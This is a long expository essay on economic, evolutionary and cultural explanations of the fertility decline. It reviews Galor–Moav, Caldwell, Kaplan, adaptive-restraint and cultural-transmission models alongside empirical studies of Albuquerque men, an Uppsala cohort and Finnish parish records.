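State pensions came too late to have started the fertility decline in the United States, which set up Social Security in 1935. Women born in 1886–1890 were at least 45 by then and had averaged 3.15 births, against 5.59 for women born sixty years earlier. Private savings could have mattered sooner, but Bryan Caplan argues in a 2013 Econlib blog post that children were never a good retirement plan, because land, moneylending or even cash under the mattress paid better. He adds that people rarely lived long enough to benefit from such a plan. This second argument is less convincing,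 because average life expectancy was low largely because so many children died, and people who reached parenthood had a fair chance of growing old.

Galor and Moav (2002), in *Natural Selection and the Origin of Economic Growth*, doubt that the prospect of support from their children in old age affected births among early humans, since other animals reproduce without it. They accept that it may explain part of the demographic transition but think it matters little in rich countries today.

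The demographer John Caldwell proposed a broader theory in 1976. In peasant families, children work from an early age and later support their parents, so over a lifetime more wealth passes from children to parents than the other way. The theory predicts high fertility under these conditions because large families are profitable. It predicts that fertility falls when children go to school instead of working, because they then cost their parents more than they bring in, and parents want few of them.

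Evidence from foragers doesn't fit Caldwell's theory. Forager parents feed their children for many years, so wealth flows from parents to children, yet foragers have far more children than people in rich countries. Galor and Moav cite Hillard Kaplan's 1994 work as one of several studies that fail to support the theory. The direction of the flow also can't explain how many children people have after it reverses. Parents who wanted only a financial return would then have none, so those who have two must want them for some other reason.

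### Rising returns to schooling

Oded Galor and David Weil explain the transition mainly by technological change. In their model, a larger population produces new techniques faster. Faster change makes education more valuable, because educated workers adapt to new methods more easily. Parents respond by having fewer children and educating them longer, which speeds up technological change further. Births should therefore fall when technological change accelerates, whatever a country's income. Galor and Moav note in support that western European countries with quite different incomes went through the transition at about the same time.

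The model's difficulty is that technical progress also makes parents richer, and richer parents can afford more children. In England and Wales, average schooling rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–1805 to 5.2 for those born in 1852–1856, but fertility kept rising until 1871. It then fell quickly, from 154 births a year per 1,000 women aged 15–44 in the 1870s to 109 in 1901–1910. Galor and Weil can explain both periods by assuming that the income effect dominated first and the schooling effect later, but they would need a separate measure of the return to schooling to predict when the switch would come. France's early decline is harder to explain, because Britain industrialised first.

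### When selection changes the taste itself

Galor and Moav add natural selection to this account. People in their model differ in how much they value the quality of their children, and they pass this preference on unchanged to their descendants. Collins, in *Economic growth and evolution*, calls theirs the first model of an evolutionary trigger for the Industrial Revolution.

Each person must first earn a subsistence income *c̃* and can spend only the remaining time on children. With potential income *z*, that leaves a share 1 − *c̃*/*z* of their time. Once people are rich enough, they choose to spend a fixed share *γ* instead. A child takes *τ* units of time plus *e* units for education, so the number of children is

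*n* = (share of time spent on children)/(*τ* + *e*).

The following example uses invented numbers, with *c̃* = 1, *γ* = 0.3 and *τ* = 0.08. The "quantity type" spends nothing on education at first, while the "quality type" spends 0.02 per child and earns more because its parents were educated. Each child has one parent in this model, so one child per person is enough to replace a generation.

| Economy | Type | Potential income | Share of time on children | Time per child | Children |
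|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Quantity | 1.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 1.1 |
| Poor | Quality | 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| Rich | Quantity | 2.20 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 3.8 |
| Rich | Quality | 2.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3.0 |
| Rich, fast technical change | Quantity | 2.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| Rich, fast technical change | Quality | 2.50 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 1.4 |

In a poor economy, the quality type's higher income leaves more time for raising children, so this type has more of them and spreads. As it becomes common, education and technical progress increase. Eventually nobody is close to subsistence, and the extra income no longer leads to more children. The quantity type then has more children, because each one takes less time to raise. In the last two rows, rapid technical change has led both types to spend another 0.12 on educating each child, and births fall for both.

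In Galor and Moav's model, the drop in births is still a response to the return on schooling. Selection helped create the conditions for it by spreading a taste for educated children while most people were poor. That taste later becomes a reproductive disadvantage, so the model has its own mismatch between preferences and fitness, and Galor and Moav expect selection to start reversing the spread of that taste.

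They offer lactose tolerance as evidence that selection can change human traits within ten thousand years, and Danish twin data as evidence that genes influence how many children people have. Neither shows that a taste for child quality is inherited. They concede that the historical data are too poor for a careful test. Families could also pass on the taste through upbringing, so it could spread without any genetic change.

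### Below replacement level

In the time-cost example, as the mother's wage rises relative to other income, births fall toward 3 but never below it. For births to fall to replacement level, about 2.1, each child would have to take at least 0.14 of her time instead of 0.1. For them to fall to Taiwan's 2025 rate of 0.695, each child would have to take at least 0.43. So very low fertility in rich countries must come mostly from how much parents put into each child, or from something this model leaves out.

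A change in taste would produce the same fall in births. With the time cost still at 0.1 and no other income, births also fall to 0.695 if the weight on children in the utility function drops from 0.3 to 0.07. Researchers therefore can't tell from birth rates alone whether parents feel that a child now demands far more or have come to care less about having one. Measuring the time and money that parents spend would help, but parents choose those amounts too, so they may also reflect a change in taste.

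The example also treats all mothers as alike and lets them have fractions of a child. An actual rate of 0.7 combines women who have no children with women who have one or two. Women who never find a partner, or who start too late, are not responding to the price of a second child as the formula describes. Kaplan's explanation for below-replacement fertility, which relies on long education and delay, accounts for such cases better.

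Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) describe a recent fall in births among poorer and less educated women. These women usually give up less in wages when they have a child than professional women in rich countries do. A theory based on the mother's wage therefore explains their falling fertility less easily than one based on what parents expect to spend on each child's schooling.

### Where economic and evolutionary explanations meet

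Lam finds that economic and evolutionary models both explain small families by the quantity–quality trade-off. They also share a central weakness, which is that they can fit almost any birth rate. Economists can do this by adjusting the preferences they assume. Lam observes that if Italy's fertility were six children per woman, economists could explain it just as easily by saying that richer people want more children. His model rules out only a fall in both the number and the quality of children when income or schooling rises.

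Evolutionary theory could narrow this down by explaining where the preferences came from. On this view, parents inherited the foragers' tendency to invest more in a child when the payoff is high. The return on education may now be many times higher than any payoff their ancestors met, so they invest heavily in very few children. The return on education then explains when births fell, and the evolved preference explains why people reacted as they did. Kaplan's theory of embodied capital already combines the two explanations. But Lam adds that an evolutionary explanation of this kind can also fit nearly any pattern unless it specifies how strong the inherited preference is.

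Becker also suggested that small families might still serve fitness, because well-educated children could be more likely to survive and reproduce. Lam objects that this requires the children to behave differently from their parents. For parents to gain grandchildren by raising two children instead of six, each of the two must have more than three times as many children as each of the six would have had. But the two grow up in conditions similar to their parents' and have the same reasons to stop at two. Some later generation would need enormous families to make up the loss. The objection is strong unless well-provided families gain an advantage that does not depend on having more children later, such as surviving a disaster that ends other family lines.

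Economic and evolutionary explanations differ most clearly in what they predict when people receive money, such as an inheritance, without a change in wages or the return to schooling. In the time-cost example, raising other income from 1 to 2 while the wage stays at 1 increases births from 6 to 9. But if people evolved to keep accumulating wealth, or to spend whatever it takes for their children to keep up with the neighbours' children, they may put the inheritance into savings or better schools and have no more children than before. The explanations also differ in what they predict if the return to schooling falls. Parents who respond only to prices should start having larger families as soon as they notice the fall, while parents with an evolved desire to keep up with others may go on spending as much on each child as long as their neighbours do.

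## Models in which low fertility is adaptive or spreads by culture

Lam doubted that small families could be adaptive, because children who are well provided for tend to have only two children themselves. Several biologists and anthropologists have built models that could answer this objection, in which wealth or status protects a family line over many generations. Others accept that small families reduce fitness and explain them by how people learn from one another. Both approaches compete with Kaplan's theory that evolved motives now lead parents to invest too much in each child.

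### How fewer children could mean more descendants

The ornithologist David Lack proposed that birds lay as many eggs as the largest number of young they can feed. Biologists tested this by moving newly hatched chicks between nests. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016), in *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, report that the original brood size did best in some studies and enlarged broods did better in others. Kestrels with enlarged broods raised more young that season, but fewer of the parents survived to breed again, so their total fitness was lower.

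In humans, the cost of a large family might appear even later, among grandchildren or great-grandchildren. Grafen (1998), in *Fertility and Labour Supply in Femina economica*, put this idea in a general form. He imagined an all-female species whose members divide their time between paid work and raising daughters of different types, such as skilled and unskilled workers. At an evolutionary equilibrium, he proved, mothers act as if they were maximising

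*z*₁*h*₁ + *z*₂*h*₂ + …,

where *h*ᵢ is the number of daughters of type *i* and *z*ᵢ is the reproductive value of that type, meaning roughly its contribution to the gene pool of distant generations. If a skilled daughter has a value of 3 and an unskilled one a value of 1, then two skilled daughters are worth more than five unskilled ones.

The result also bears on Vining's point that high status no longer brings more children. If skilled mothers have only skilled daughters and unskilled mothers only unskilled ones, both must have the same number of daughters for the two groups' shares of the population to stay constant, but their reproductive values can still differ greatly. Grafen left open whether real differences are large enough to make small families worthwhile.

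In Alan Rogers's 1990 model, as in his later work on inheritance, having fewer children is adaptive because wealth helps children reproduce. Colleran adds that models of this kind rely on families at the bottom of society failing to reproduce.

In an example with invented numbers, each child has one parent, as in Grafen's model, and parents with property have one, two or four children. Descendants who keep the property repeat their parents' family size. Those who lose it have half a child on average, and their children have no property either.

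| Children per propertied parent | Of whom keep the property | Great-grandchildren | Descendants in the 4th generation | Descendants in the 10th generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 1.2 |

Parents of four still have the most great-grandchildren, but parents of two have the most descendants from the fourth generation on. This result assumes that people without property average 0.5 children. If they average 1.4, parents of four continue to have more descendants than parents of two in all later generations.

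Whether low fertility is adaptive also depends on how parents divide the estate. Mace suggests that large families may have been easier to manage when one child inherited the farm and the others went into business, the army or the church. Under that custom, a fourth child does not reduce the heir's inheritance, so parents have less reason to stop at two.

Mace's model of inheritance and family size is based on societies in which children need family wealth to marry. In the Gambian community she studied, a man needs fields and a bride-price, and he usually depends on his father's family for both. Limiting family size is adaptive in these conditions because a son who cannot afford to marry is unlikely to have children. According to Colleran, early models of this kind showed that higher costs of marriage and child-rearing could in principle make the best family size very small.

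Colleran does not count Mace's model among those in which today's low fertility is adaptive. A market economy offers unlimited opportunities to accumulate wealth and compete for status, so parents may keep saving for each child even when this no longer increases their number of descendants. That makes Mace's model partly a mismatch theory, like Kaplan's.

### Crises and contests

James Boone and Karen Kessler proposed in 1999 that status works as insurance. They assume that a population occasionally has a crisis, such as a famine, and that high-status families survive it better because they have first claim on scarce resources. A family that has fewer children to gain status leaves fewer descendants than others in ordinary times, but catches up when a crisis comes.

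Suppose that ordinary family lines multiply by *g* each generation and status-seeking lines by a smaller number *h*. After *k* generations, a crisis leaves a share *S* of the ordinary lines and a larger share *T* of the status-seeking ones. Seeking status pays if

(*g*/*h*)ᵏ < *T*/*S*.

Suppose ordinary families multiply by *g* = 1.3 per generation and status seekers by *h* = 1.1, and that 20% of ordinary families and 80% of status seekers survive a crisis. Status seekers then leave more descendants in the long run as long as crises come at least every eight generations. But if ordinary families leave twice as many children per generation as status seekers, a crisis must come every generation. Protection against crises can therefore make a slightly smaller family adaptive much more easily than a very small one.

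Sergey Orlov extended this approach in a project at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis. In his model, when crises are mild, the wage gap determines whether a family does better by having many children or by educating a few. If mortality is severe enough, investing in status is the best strategy whatever the wage gap.

Hill and Reeve use game theory to study contests between parents, in which having fewer children is advantageous because a child's prospects depend on how much other parents invest in theirs. If one family pays for extra schooling, its neighbours' children fall behind unless they get it too, so spending can keep rising.

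A simple contest model, not Hill and Reeve's own, illustrates the effect. Raising a child takes one unit of resources plus *x* units of preparation. The child's chance of winning one of a fixed number of breeding places is proportional to *xᵃ*, where *a*, between 0 and 1, measures how much preparation matters. A parent with *R* units does best by putting *x* = *a*/(1 − *a*) units into preparing each child and having *R*(1 − *a*) children.

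With 12 units, parents have six children when *a* is 0.5 and three when it is 0.75. The number of places is the same, so each parent still averages one breeding child, and the extra preparation produces no additional descendants. But a parent who went back to six children while everyone else had three would average only 0.88 breeding children. Small families are adaptive here in the sense that nobody gains by having more.

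Here too, doubling parents' resources doubles their births, so richer parents have fewer children only if they face a harsher contest. With 24 units, they would have only two children if *a* rose to 11/12. Mace cites some evidence that siblings compete more intensely for parental investment in wealthier households. In a large group of British children, those with many siblings were shorter, did worse in exams and received less of their parents' time, despite free schools and health care. These children were worse off, but that doesn't show that they went on to have fewer descendants.

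### The missing payoff

These models all predict that the number of descendants many generations later is highest at an intermediate family size. Counting children can't test this, because in most of the models large families have more descendants at first. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder found only one study of high-fertility, high-mortality societies in which the very largest families had fewer surviving children than slightly smaller ones. Wealth may have hidden some of the disadvantage of large families, since rich parents can afford both more children and better care for each. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder also cite a Swedish study in which descendants of small families did better at school and earned more, but conclude that such gains have not led to greater reproductive success.

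Colleran reports that when Bobbi Low, Carl Simon and Kermyt Anderson simulated competition between family lines, they found it extremely difficult to create conditions in which lines that bred late and had few children replaced lines that bred early and had many. Part of the difficulty is probably that early breeders have shorter generations. A line that breeds at 20 goes through three generations in the time a line that breeds at 30 goes through two, so if the early line multiplies by 1.2 each generation, the late line must multiply by 1.31 to keep up.

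Colleran found no evidence that small families had ever "cashed in" their advantages for more descendants. Cully and Shenk (2024), in *Ecological Evolutionary Demography*, are more positive, writing that research on the adaptive value of demographic behaviour has provided a solution to the paradox of the transition. The models solve it in principle by showing that restraint is compatible with natural selection. Whether they explain actual low fertility depends on how often poor families die out and how much status helps in a crisis, both of which have to be measured.

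Grafen sketched a possible historical test. English births began to fall dramatically in about 1870, around when demand for completely unskilled labour was shrinking. If unskilled men could no longer afford to marry, parents might have gained grandchildren by having fewer children and training them better. Fertility fell fastest among groups who could educate their children and stayed high among miners, whose towns still had work for unskilled men and children. For this explanation to hold, the surplus of unskilled workers must have come before the fall in births, parents must have noticed it, and their children's better prospects must have made up for the smaller number. Grafen thought the explanation might well prove untenable. The first two conditions also fit the economic theories, so only the third would show that small families increased parents' fitness.

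### How learning can spread a costly practice

Researchers who study cultural evolution treat ideas and customs as spreading or dying out partly independently of their carriers' genes. According to *Cultural change beyond adoption dynamics*, their models concern the success of the behaviour itself, often regardless of its effect on an individual's fitness. A custom that leads its followers to have fewer children can still spread if they pass it on to enough other people.

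People may have evolved to copy successful or respected people because copying saves years of trial and error. A young farmer who copies the best farmer in the village can't tell which habits explain the man's success, so he also picks up useless and harmful ones. Suppose the useful habits add half a surviving child on average and the harmful ones subtract a fifth of one. Copying still raises fitness, so selection favours it, and the harmful habits spread too. If successful people later start having two fewer children than everyone else, copying them lowers fitness, but selection needs many generations to change the tendency to copy.

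Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used this reasoning in the 1980s to explain how small families could begin. They considered positions of influence, such as teaching, that few people can hold. The explanation has four steps:

1. People compete for these positions, and those who delay or limit childbearing have more time to qualify for them.
2. The positions therefore go disproportionately to people with small families.
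3. Teachers influence many pupils, who learn to value the same kind of success.
4. Some of the pupils compete for such positions in turn, and have fewer children as a result.

The teachers don't have to recommend small families. Their pupils only have to admire them and want similar careers.

Some invented numbers show when this process can overcome natural selection. Suppose people who put their careers first have half as many children as others but are three times as likely to become teachers. Young people take their values from a parent with weight *A* and from a teacher with weight 1 − *A*. While putting careers first is rare, the share of people who do so multiplies each generation by

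0.5*A* + 3(1 − *A*).

When parents' weight, *A*, is 0.7, this is 1.25, so the attitude spreads even though it halves the number of children. It levels off when a quarter of the population holds it. If *A* falls to 0.5, three-quarters eventually hold it. A moderate shift of influence from parents to teachers can therefore greatly change how many children people have.

### Losing touch with relatives

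*Influences on Communication about Reproduction* (Newson, Postmes and colleagues, 2006) proposes that modernisation reduced fertility by changing whom people talk to. Relatives share genes, so selection may have made them slightly more inclined than friends to encourage each other to reproduce successfully. In a village full of relatives, this encouragement helps keep large families normal. Once people move away for school and work, they talk mostly to non-relatives, and each generation grows up with slightly weaker expectations about having children.

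In their model, a share *p* of the population holds a high-fertility norm. Parents who hold the low norm still teach the high one with probability *B*. Non-relatives do the reverse, and for simplicity suppose their bias is equally strong. With *A* again as the parents' weight, the share in the next generation is

*p*′ = *p* + *AB*(1 − *p*) − (1 − *A*)*Bp*,

before allowing for differences in how many children people have. The share eventually settles at *A*. If parents' weight falls from 0.9 to 0.3, support for large families therefore falls from 90% to 30%, although nobody's biases have changed.

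Newson and colleagues' equations suggest that weak biases act slowly, although they argue that even weak biases can have large effects over a few generations. With biases of 5%, it takes thirteen or fourteen generations to get halfway to the new level, whereas most of the European decline took about three. Natural selection is a bigger obstacle to the spread of the low norm. If people with the high norm have twice as many children, 96% of the population still holds the high norm when *A* is 0.3. For that share to fall below half, both biases would have to exceed 80%. This may overstate the effect of selection, because the equations also make people with many children more common among the non-relatives who teach the young. Newson and colleagues acknowledge that selection should weaken as parents lose influence.

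They also tested the supposed bias on 379 women, who read about a young woman asking an older one whether to have a baby. Participants played the older woman, who was either the young woman's mother or her friend. When the circumstances were good, the odds that a participant personally favoured pregnancy were about twice as high in the mother's role as in the friend's. When the young woman's husband was dying, the odds in the mother's role were less than a third of those in the friend's. The difference between the two situations was statistically significant and fits the idea that relatives favour successful reproduction, not simply more births.

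But playing a mother rather than a friend had no clear effect on the advice the women wrote, and the theory is about what people tell each other. The experiment also didn't show that friends actively discourage births, as non-relatives do in the model. It is better evidence that people judge a daughter's pregnancy differently from a friend's than it is for the theory's explanation of the transition.

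### Schooling and the spread of small families

In a 2004 model, Yasuo Ihara and Marcus Feldman showed how parents could lose influence over family size. The model has two preferences, one for education and one for small families. Parents pass on the preference for education with a slight bias in its favour, perhaps because they want to invest in their children, so average education rises. As it rises, young people learn more from teachers and other adults outside the family. A preference for small families can then spread from those adults faster than it could from parent to child.

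In this model, parents who want their children educated unintentionally help spread small families. Jeremy Kendal, Ihara and Feldman adapted it to contraception, with ideas passing between peers. They found that contraception could spread even against strong natural selection if peers had enough influence and people were not too inclined to conform to the existing norm of large families. Colleran explains that such models can also reproduce the delay between the fall in deaths and the fall in births. In Kendal's version, the delay disappears if average education doesn't affect how quickly ideas spread.

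Another model by Elhanan Borenstein and colleagues includes contact between groups. People in a less educated group can pick up the small-family norm from a more educated one, and so adopt it at a lower level of education than they would in isolation. This would help explain why fertility has fallen in some places at lower levels of development than in neighbouring places where the decline began earlier.

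Mace is cautious about how far copying extends to decisions this important. She notes that mathematical simulations suggest cultural rules that harm fitness rarely become established. She thinks people may copy others when choosing a type of contraceptive but rely more on costs and benefits when deciding whether to use one at all. Newson and colleagues reply to a similar objection by pointing out how much help human mothers need. A woman who ignored her group's view of when to have children risked losing that help, so accepting the group's norms could benefit her.

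### Origin, spread and maintenance

Colleran divides fertility decline into the origin of low fertility, its spread through the population and its maintenance afterwards. These three stages may have different causes, and some models that seem to be rivals explain different stages.

The models of Rogers, Mace, Boone and Kessler, and Hill and Reeve concern how the fertility decline began, as do Kaplan's theory, Boyd and Richerson's account of competition for positions, and the loss of kin influence. These explanations compete, because each gives a different main reason why the first couples to have fewer children did so. They also lead to different predictions. Those couples' descendants should eventually outnumber the descendants of larger families if restraint is adaptive, but there is no reason to expect this if the cause was competition for influence or the loss of contact with relatives.

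Ihara and Feldman's model and its successors describe how low fertility spreads, and are compatible with almost any account of how it began. They usually assume that high-status people already have small families, which, as Colleran points out, leaves open why those people started having fewer children. Wealthy parents might first have limited their families to pay for schooling, as Kaplan proposes, and clerks and shopkeepers might then have copied them. The main alternative to copying is that each group responded to its own rising costs. These two explanations can be hard to separate even in principle, because the behaviour of successful parents is also useful information about what raising a child requires. Field studies that compare economic and social influences have had mixed results.

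Researchers have paid less attention to why fertility stays low than to why it first fell. Martin Kolk and colleagues found that if children copy their parents' preferences closely, high fertility always returns, because people who want large families have more children to pass the preference on to. Low fertility lasted only when new lifestyles that go with small families kept appearing and children could adopt preferences different from their parents'. A model that explains the original decline may therefore fail to explain why fertility stays low, unless the conditions that caused the decline also persist.

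### Whether cultural spread is a kind of mismatch

A cultural explanation can also be a mismatch explanation, which requires an evolved trait and a changed environment. The inclination to copy respected people is plausibly an evolved trait, and mass schooling and large networks of non-relatives are new. Newson and colleagues call the modern pattern of social interaction an evolutionary novelty. Their theory is a mismatch explanation, as is any version of Boyd and Richerson's in which small families spread because teachers and other non-relatives have gained influence.

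Cultural evolutionists, however, often use fertility decline to argue against explaining modern behaviour by outdated adaptations. Copying would sometimes spread harmful practices even in the environment where it evolved, as in the example of the young farmer, because such harm is a normal side effect of learning quickly from others. In his work on time preference, Rogers discusses the view that natural selection shaped the capacity for culture, so that people tend to learn what selection would have favoured anyway, and the opposite view that learning and culture shape preferences independently of selection. He considers neither entirely correct.

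Small families probably involve both kinds of loss. A cultural account is a mismatch account to the extent that modern conditions made the old learning rules more harmful to fitness. But the rules alone don't explain why people copied small families instead of some other practice. That also depends on who had prestige and how they lived, and the schools and professions that shaped this are themselves products of cultural change.

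Which evolved trait is responsible for low fertility depends on which explanation is right. In Kaplan's theory, people everywhere share a strong motive to invest in their children, and it leads to small families wherever the returns on that investment are high enough. If learning is the main cause, people in the same economy can want very different numbers of children depending on whom they learn from. Old Order Anabaptists, such as the Amish, live in the United States and adopt some of its technology, yet they often have large families. This fits the learning account well, although groups that keep apart from the surrounding society may also need to spend less preparing each child for it.

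## Whether smaller families leave more descendants later

Models of adaptive restraint predict that the number of later descendants rises with the number of children, peaks near the family size most people choose, and then falls. If it keeps rising instead, people with small families are losing fitness.

As Lam's objection implied, only a severe trade-off produces a hump. Suppose each child in a family of two has 1.8 children, which gives the parents 3.6 grandchildren. In a family of four, each child could have a third fewer children and the parents would still have 4.8 grandchildren. The larger family falls behind only if having two more siblings reduces each child's number of children by more than half, to below 0.9.

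### Men in Albuquerque

Hillard Kaplan, Jane Lancaster and colleagues published an early test of whether smaller families leave more descendants in 1995, using men from Albuquerque, New Mexico. *Paternal Care by Genetic Fathers and Stepfathers I* (Anderson, Kaplan and Lancaster, 1999) reports that the team recruited the men at the county's motor vehicle office between 1990 and 1993. About 7,100 men gave a seven-minute interview. About 1,325 men aged 25 or over also gave a two- to six-hour interview covering every child they had fathered or raised.

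Kaplan and Lancaster tested whether men with about the most common number of children, which was two, had the most grandchildren. They report that men with more than twelve children had the most. Children from large families had lower earning capacity, but they had no fewer children of their own.

Few men can have had more than twelve children, so the result is weak evidence of where the optimum lies, except that it is far above two. The optimum may also be higher for men than for women, because a man can have thirteen children by several partners without any one woman going through thirteen pregnancies.

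In 2001, Mueller looked for a similar hump in several other data sets, including ones on American military personnel and German physicians. Kaplan and Lancaster describe his evidence as similar to theirs. But most soldiers and doctors probably had steady incomes, so these groups may have included few of the families that another child would harm most.

These studies stopped at the fertility of the men's children, which is too early to detect a benefit that appears only in later generations.

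### The Uppsala cohort

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, followed families for longer. They started with live births at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden from 1915 to 1929. The hospital delivered about three-quarters of the babies in the city and half of those in the surrounding countryside. After excluding babies they could not trace and 139 people who emigrated permanently before age 60, they had a cohort of 13,672. The cohort resembled Sweden as a whole in infant mortality and fertility, although more of its members came from towns.

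They then used national registers to trace the cohort's descendants to the end of 2009. By then, nearly all of the cohort's children and grandchildren had been born, but many great-grandchildren had not. Cohort members averaged 1.7 children, or 2.3 among those who had any, so about a quarter had none, including some who had died young.

Simply adding up descendants would be misleading, because a grandchild of 60 will probably have no more children, while a great-grandchild of five may have two. Goodman and colleagues therefore estimated each cohort member's fitness as

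*F* = *r*₁*v*₁ + *r*₂*v*₂ + …,

with one term for each living descendant. Here *v* is the number of children the descendant can still expect to have, and *r* is the descendant's relatedness to the cohort member: 1/2 for a child, 1/4 for a grandchild, 1/8 for a great-grandchild and 1/16 for the generation after that.

The values of *v* come from Swedish birth and death rates in 2009 for people of the same age, sex and number of children. For example, 624 of the 8,701 childless women aged about 39 had a baby that year, a chance of 7.2%. Adding up such chances over the remaining years gives the expected number of births.

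Suppose a cohort member has two children who are past childbearing, four grandchildren who can each expect another 0.5 children, and three great-grandchildren who can each expect 1.9. Her fitness is then 4 × 0.5 × 1/4 + 3 × 1.9 × 1/8, or about 1.2. Her children add nothing because they will have no more children.

Goodman and colleagues found that estimated fitness rose almost linearly with number of children across the whole range of family sizes, without peaking or levelling off. The numbers of grandchildren and great-grandchildren followed the same pattern, for people from both better-off and poorer homes. This makes fitness roughly proportional to number of children, since people without children have a fitness of zero. Someone with four children would have about 2.4 times the fitness of someone with the cohort's average of 1.7.

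Goodman and Koupil (2009) also looked for a peak in the number of grandchildren at intermediate family sizes in an earlier paper on the same cohort, *Social and biological determinants of reproductive success in Swedish males and females*. The number of grandchildren rose with the number of children in both sexes, so the pattern in Albuquerque was not limited to men.

The correlation between number of children and estimated fitness was 0.84, which suggests that researchers who can only count children can use lifetime reproductive success as a fair measure of fitness in a population like this one. The correlation is weaker evidence against an optimum at intermediate family size, because the childless quarter of the cohort would produce a positive correlation even if large families had somewhat fewer descendants than middling ones. The stronger evidence against adaptive restraint is that the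 relationship between number of children and fitness was linear.

The fitness estimate applies the same national birth rates to everyone, so it assigns a great-grandchild of a small, prosperous family the same expected number of births as any other Swede of the same age and sex. It would therefore miss any benefit of a small family that first appeared when the great-grandchildren had children. The evidence is firmest up to the cohort's grandchildren, whom Goodman and colleagues could count almost completely.

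### Better marks but no more children

Goodman and colleagues also compared cohort members by the size of the family they came from. The table gives the differences, in standard deviations, between people from larger families and people whose parents had one or two children, adjusted for parents' occupation, mother's age and conditions at birth.

| Children in the parents' family | Cohort member's school marks | Marks of the cohort member's grandchildren | Cohort member's number of children | Cohort member's estimated fitness |
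|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3–4 | −0.19 | −0.08 | +0.02 | +0.05 |
| 5–6 | −0.26 | −0.08 | +0.02 | +0.07 |
| 7 or more | −0.33 | −0.21 | +0.05 | +0.12 |

People from small families did better at school, and so did their grandchildren. They were also more likely to go to university and had higher family incomes. These advantages did not lead to more descendants. Children from the largest families died young more often, which was the only clear way a large family reduced reproductive success in this cohort. But the last two columns already include those deaths, and people from the largest families still had slightly higher estimated fitness.

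Coming from a small family helped most when the parents had non-manual jobs. One explanation Goodman and colleagues discuss is that the Swedish state paid for basic schooling regardless of family size, while richer parents could also afford extras such as private tuition. Siblings shared these extras, so each additional child disadvantaged the others more in richer families. This fits Kaplan's view that wealthier parents gained most from investing in each child.

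Adaptive restraint predicts only the first two columns of the table, while Kaplan's theory, in which parents invest too much in each child, predicts all four. The Uppsala study shows that people had fewer children than would have maximized their fitness, but it doesn't test Kaplan's account of their motives. Parents who responded to the price of schooling, or who copied respected neighbours with two children, would have produced the same table.

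### Before births fell

An extra child could do more damage in a poorer population. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* (Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa, 2008) used Finnish church registers to follow 437 mothers born between 1709 and 1815. The women averaged 6.6 births and nearly 15 grandchildren. Summer frosts and wet harvests often ruined the crops, and even in an average year 5–10% of people ate emergency foods.

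Among families without land, each birth after about the seventh added fewer grandchildren, because a smaller share of the mother's children survived and became parents. The average number of births was close to seven.

In landowning families, the share of children who became parents also fell as births increased, but those who did had more children themselves, which made up for the loss. A study that followed the children only to adulthood would have found a disadvantage to having more children and missed that it disappeared by the next generation. Differences in wealth may have hidden some of the disadvantage here too, since the group included everyone who owned land.

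The contrast between the landless Finns and the Uppsala cohort roughly fits a mismatch account. Poor Finnish mothers had about as many births as they could before the returns in later descendants began to shrink. In twentieth-century Sweden the returns didn't shrink at any family size, yet people had fewer than two children on average. But even with shrinking returns, a landless Finnish mother could still have gained something from an eighth child, and a landowning mother would have gained more, so some of the shortfall in births predates the transition.

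Bolund and Lummaa (2016), in *The effects of resource availability and the demographic transition*, directly compared Finns from before and after the fall in births. They studied people from eight parishes, including those who never had children, and used only people whose children they could all follow to at least age 45 for daughters and 50 for sons.

| Born | People | Average children | Average grandchildren | Extra grandchildren per standard deviation of extra children |
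|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1880 | 3,246 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 0.72 standard deviations |
| After 1880 | 1,005 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.74 standard deviations |

People who had more children than their contemporaries also tended to have more grandchildren, and this association was about as strong before 1880 as after. Before 1880, among the landless, the gain in grandchildren from each additional birth shrank very slightly at high numbers of births. After 1880, the relationship showed no statistically significant departure from a straight line.

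The steady average in Liu and colleagues' Finnish figures left open whether having smaller families reduced the number of descendants parents had. Bolund and Lummaa's figures suggest that it did, since parents who went on having more children than others after 1880 still had more grandchildren.

They also estimated the genetic correlation between numbers of children and grandchildren, which measures how far the same inherited differences affect both, with 1 meaning complete overlap. It was 0.79–0.92 and tended to be lower among the landless and after the transition. They cite a study of Swedish twins in which it could not be distinguished from 1. Where it is below 1, the number of grandchildren is a slightly better measure of fitness than the number of children, but a correlation this high is hard to reconcile with large families regularly having fewer grandchildren.

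### What could hide an advantage of small families

All of these studies are observational. Couples who had four children may have been healthier, more stably married or fonder of children than couples who had two, and they may have passed these traits on. If so, their children might have had large families despite having many siblings, and the data would not show the disadvantage of having those siblings.

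This could make an extra sibling seem to reduce the size of each child's own later family by less than it did. It is much harder for it to hide an optimum of two children. For that to happen in the example at the start of this section, two more siblings would have to halve each child's own family, from 1.8 to 0.9, and whatever the parents passed on would have to double it back to 1.8. The two effects would have to offset each other in a similar way at every other family size to leave a straight line.

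Twins offer a better comparison, because parents don't choose to have them. Gillespie and colleagues cite research in which twins increased a mother's fitness only where resources were abundant and fairly constant. This is consistent with the difference between landless and landowning families. It also suggests that an unplanned extra child would usually have increased fitness in a country as rich and stable as modern Sweden, although the Uppsala study didn't test this.

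Smaller families might also leave more descendants if their children's higher status helps protect the family line in rare disasters. The Uppsala study may have been too short to include such a disaster, since Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had no famine while the cohort and its descendants were growing up.

If parents of four have twice as many descendants as parents of two, a crisis would equalize the numbers only if the smaller family's higher status made its descendants twice as likely to survive. Yet in the Uppsala data, descendants of families with three or four children were only 0.08 standard deviations behind in school marks after three generations, and differences in family size explained less than 0.1% of the variation in their incomes. Such a small gap in status seems unlikely to double anyone's chance of surviving. A line that limited its families in every generation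 would keep more of its advantage, but would also fall further behind in numbers each time.

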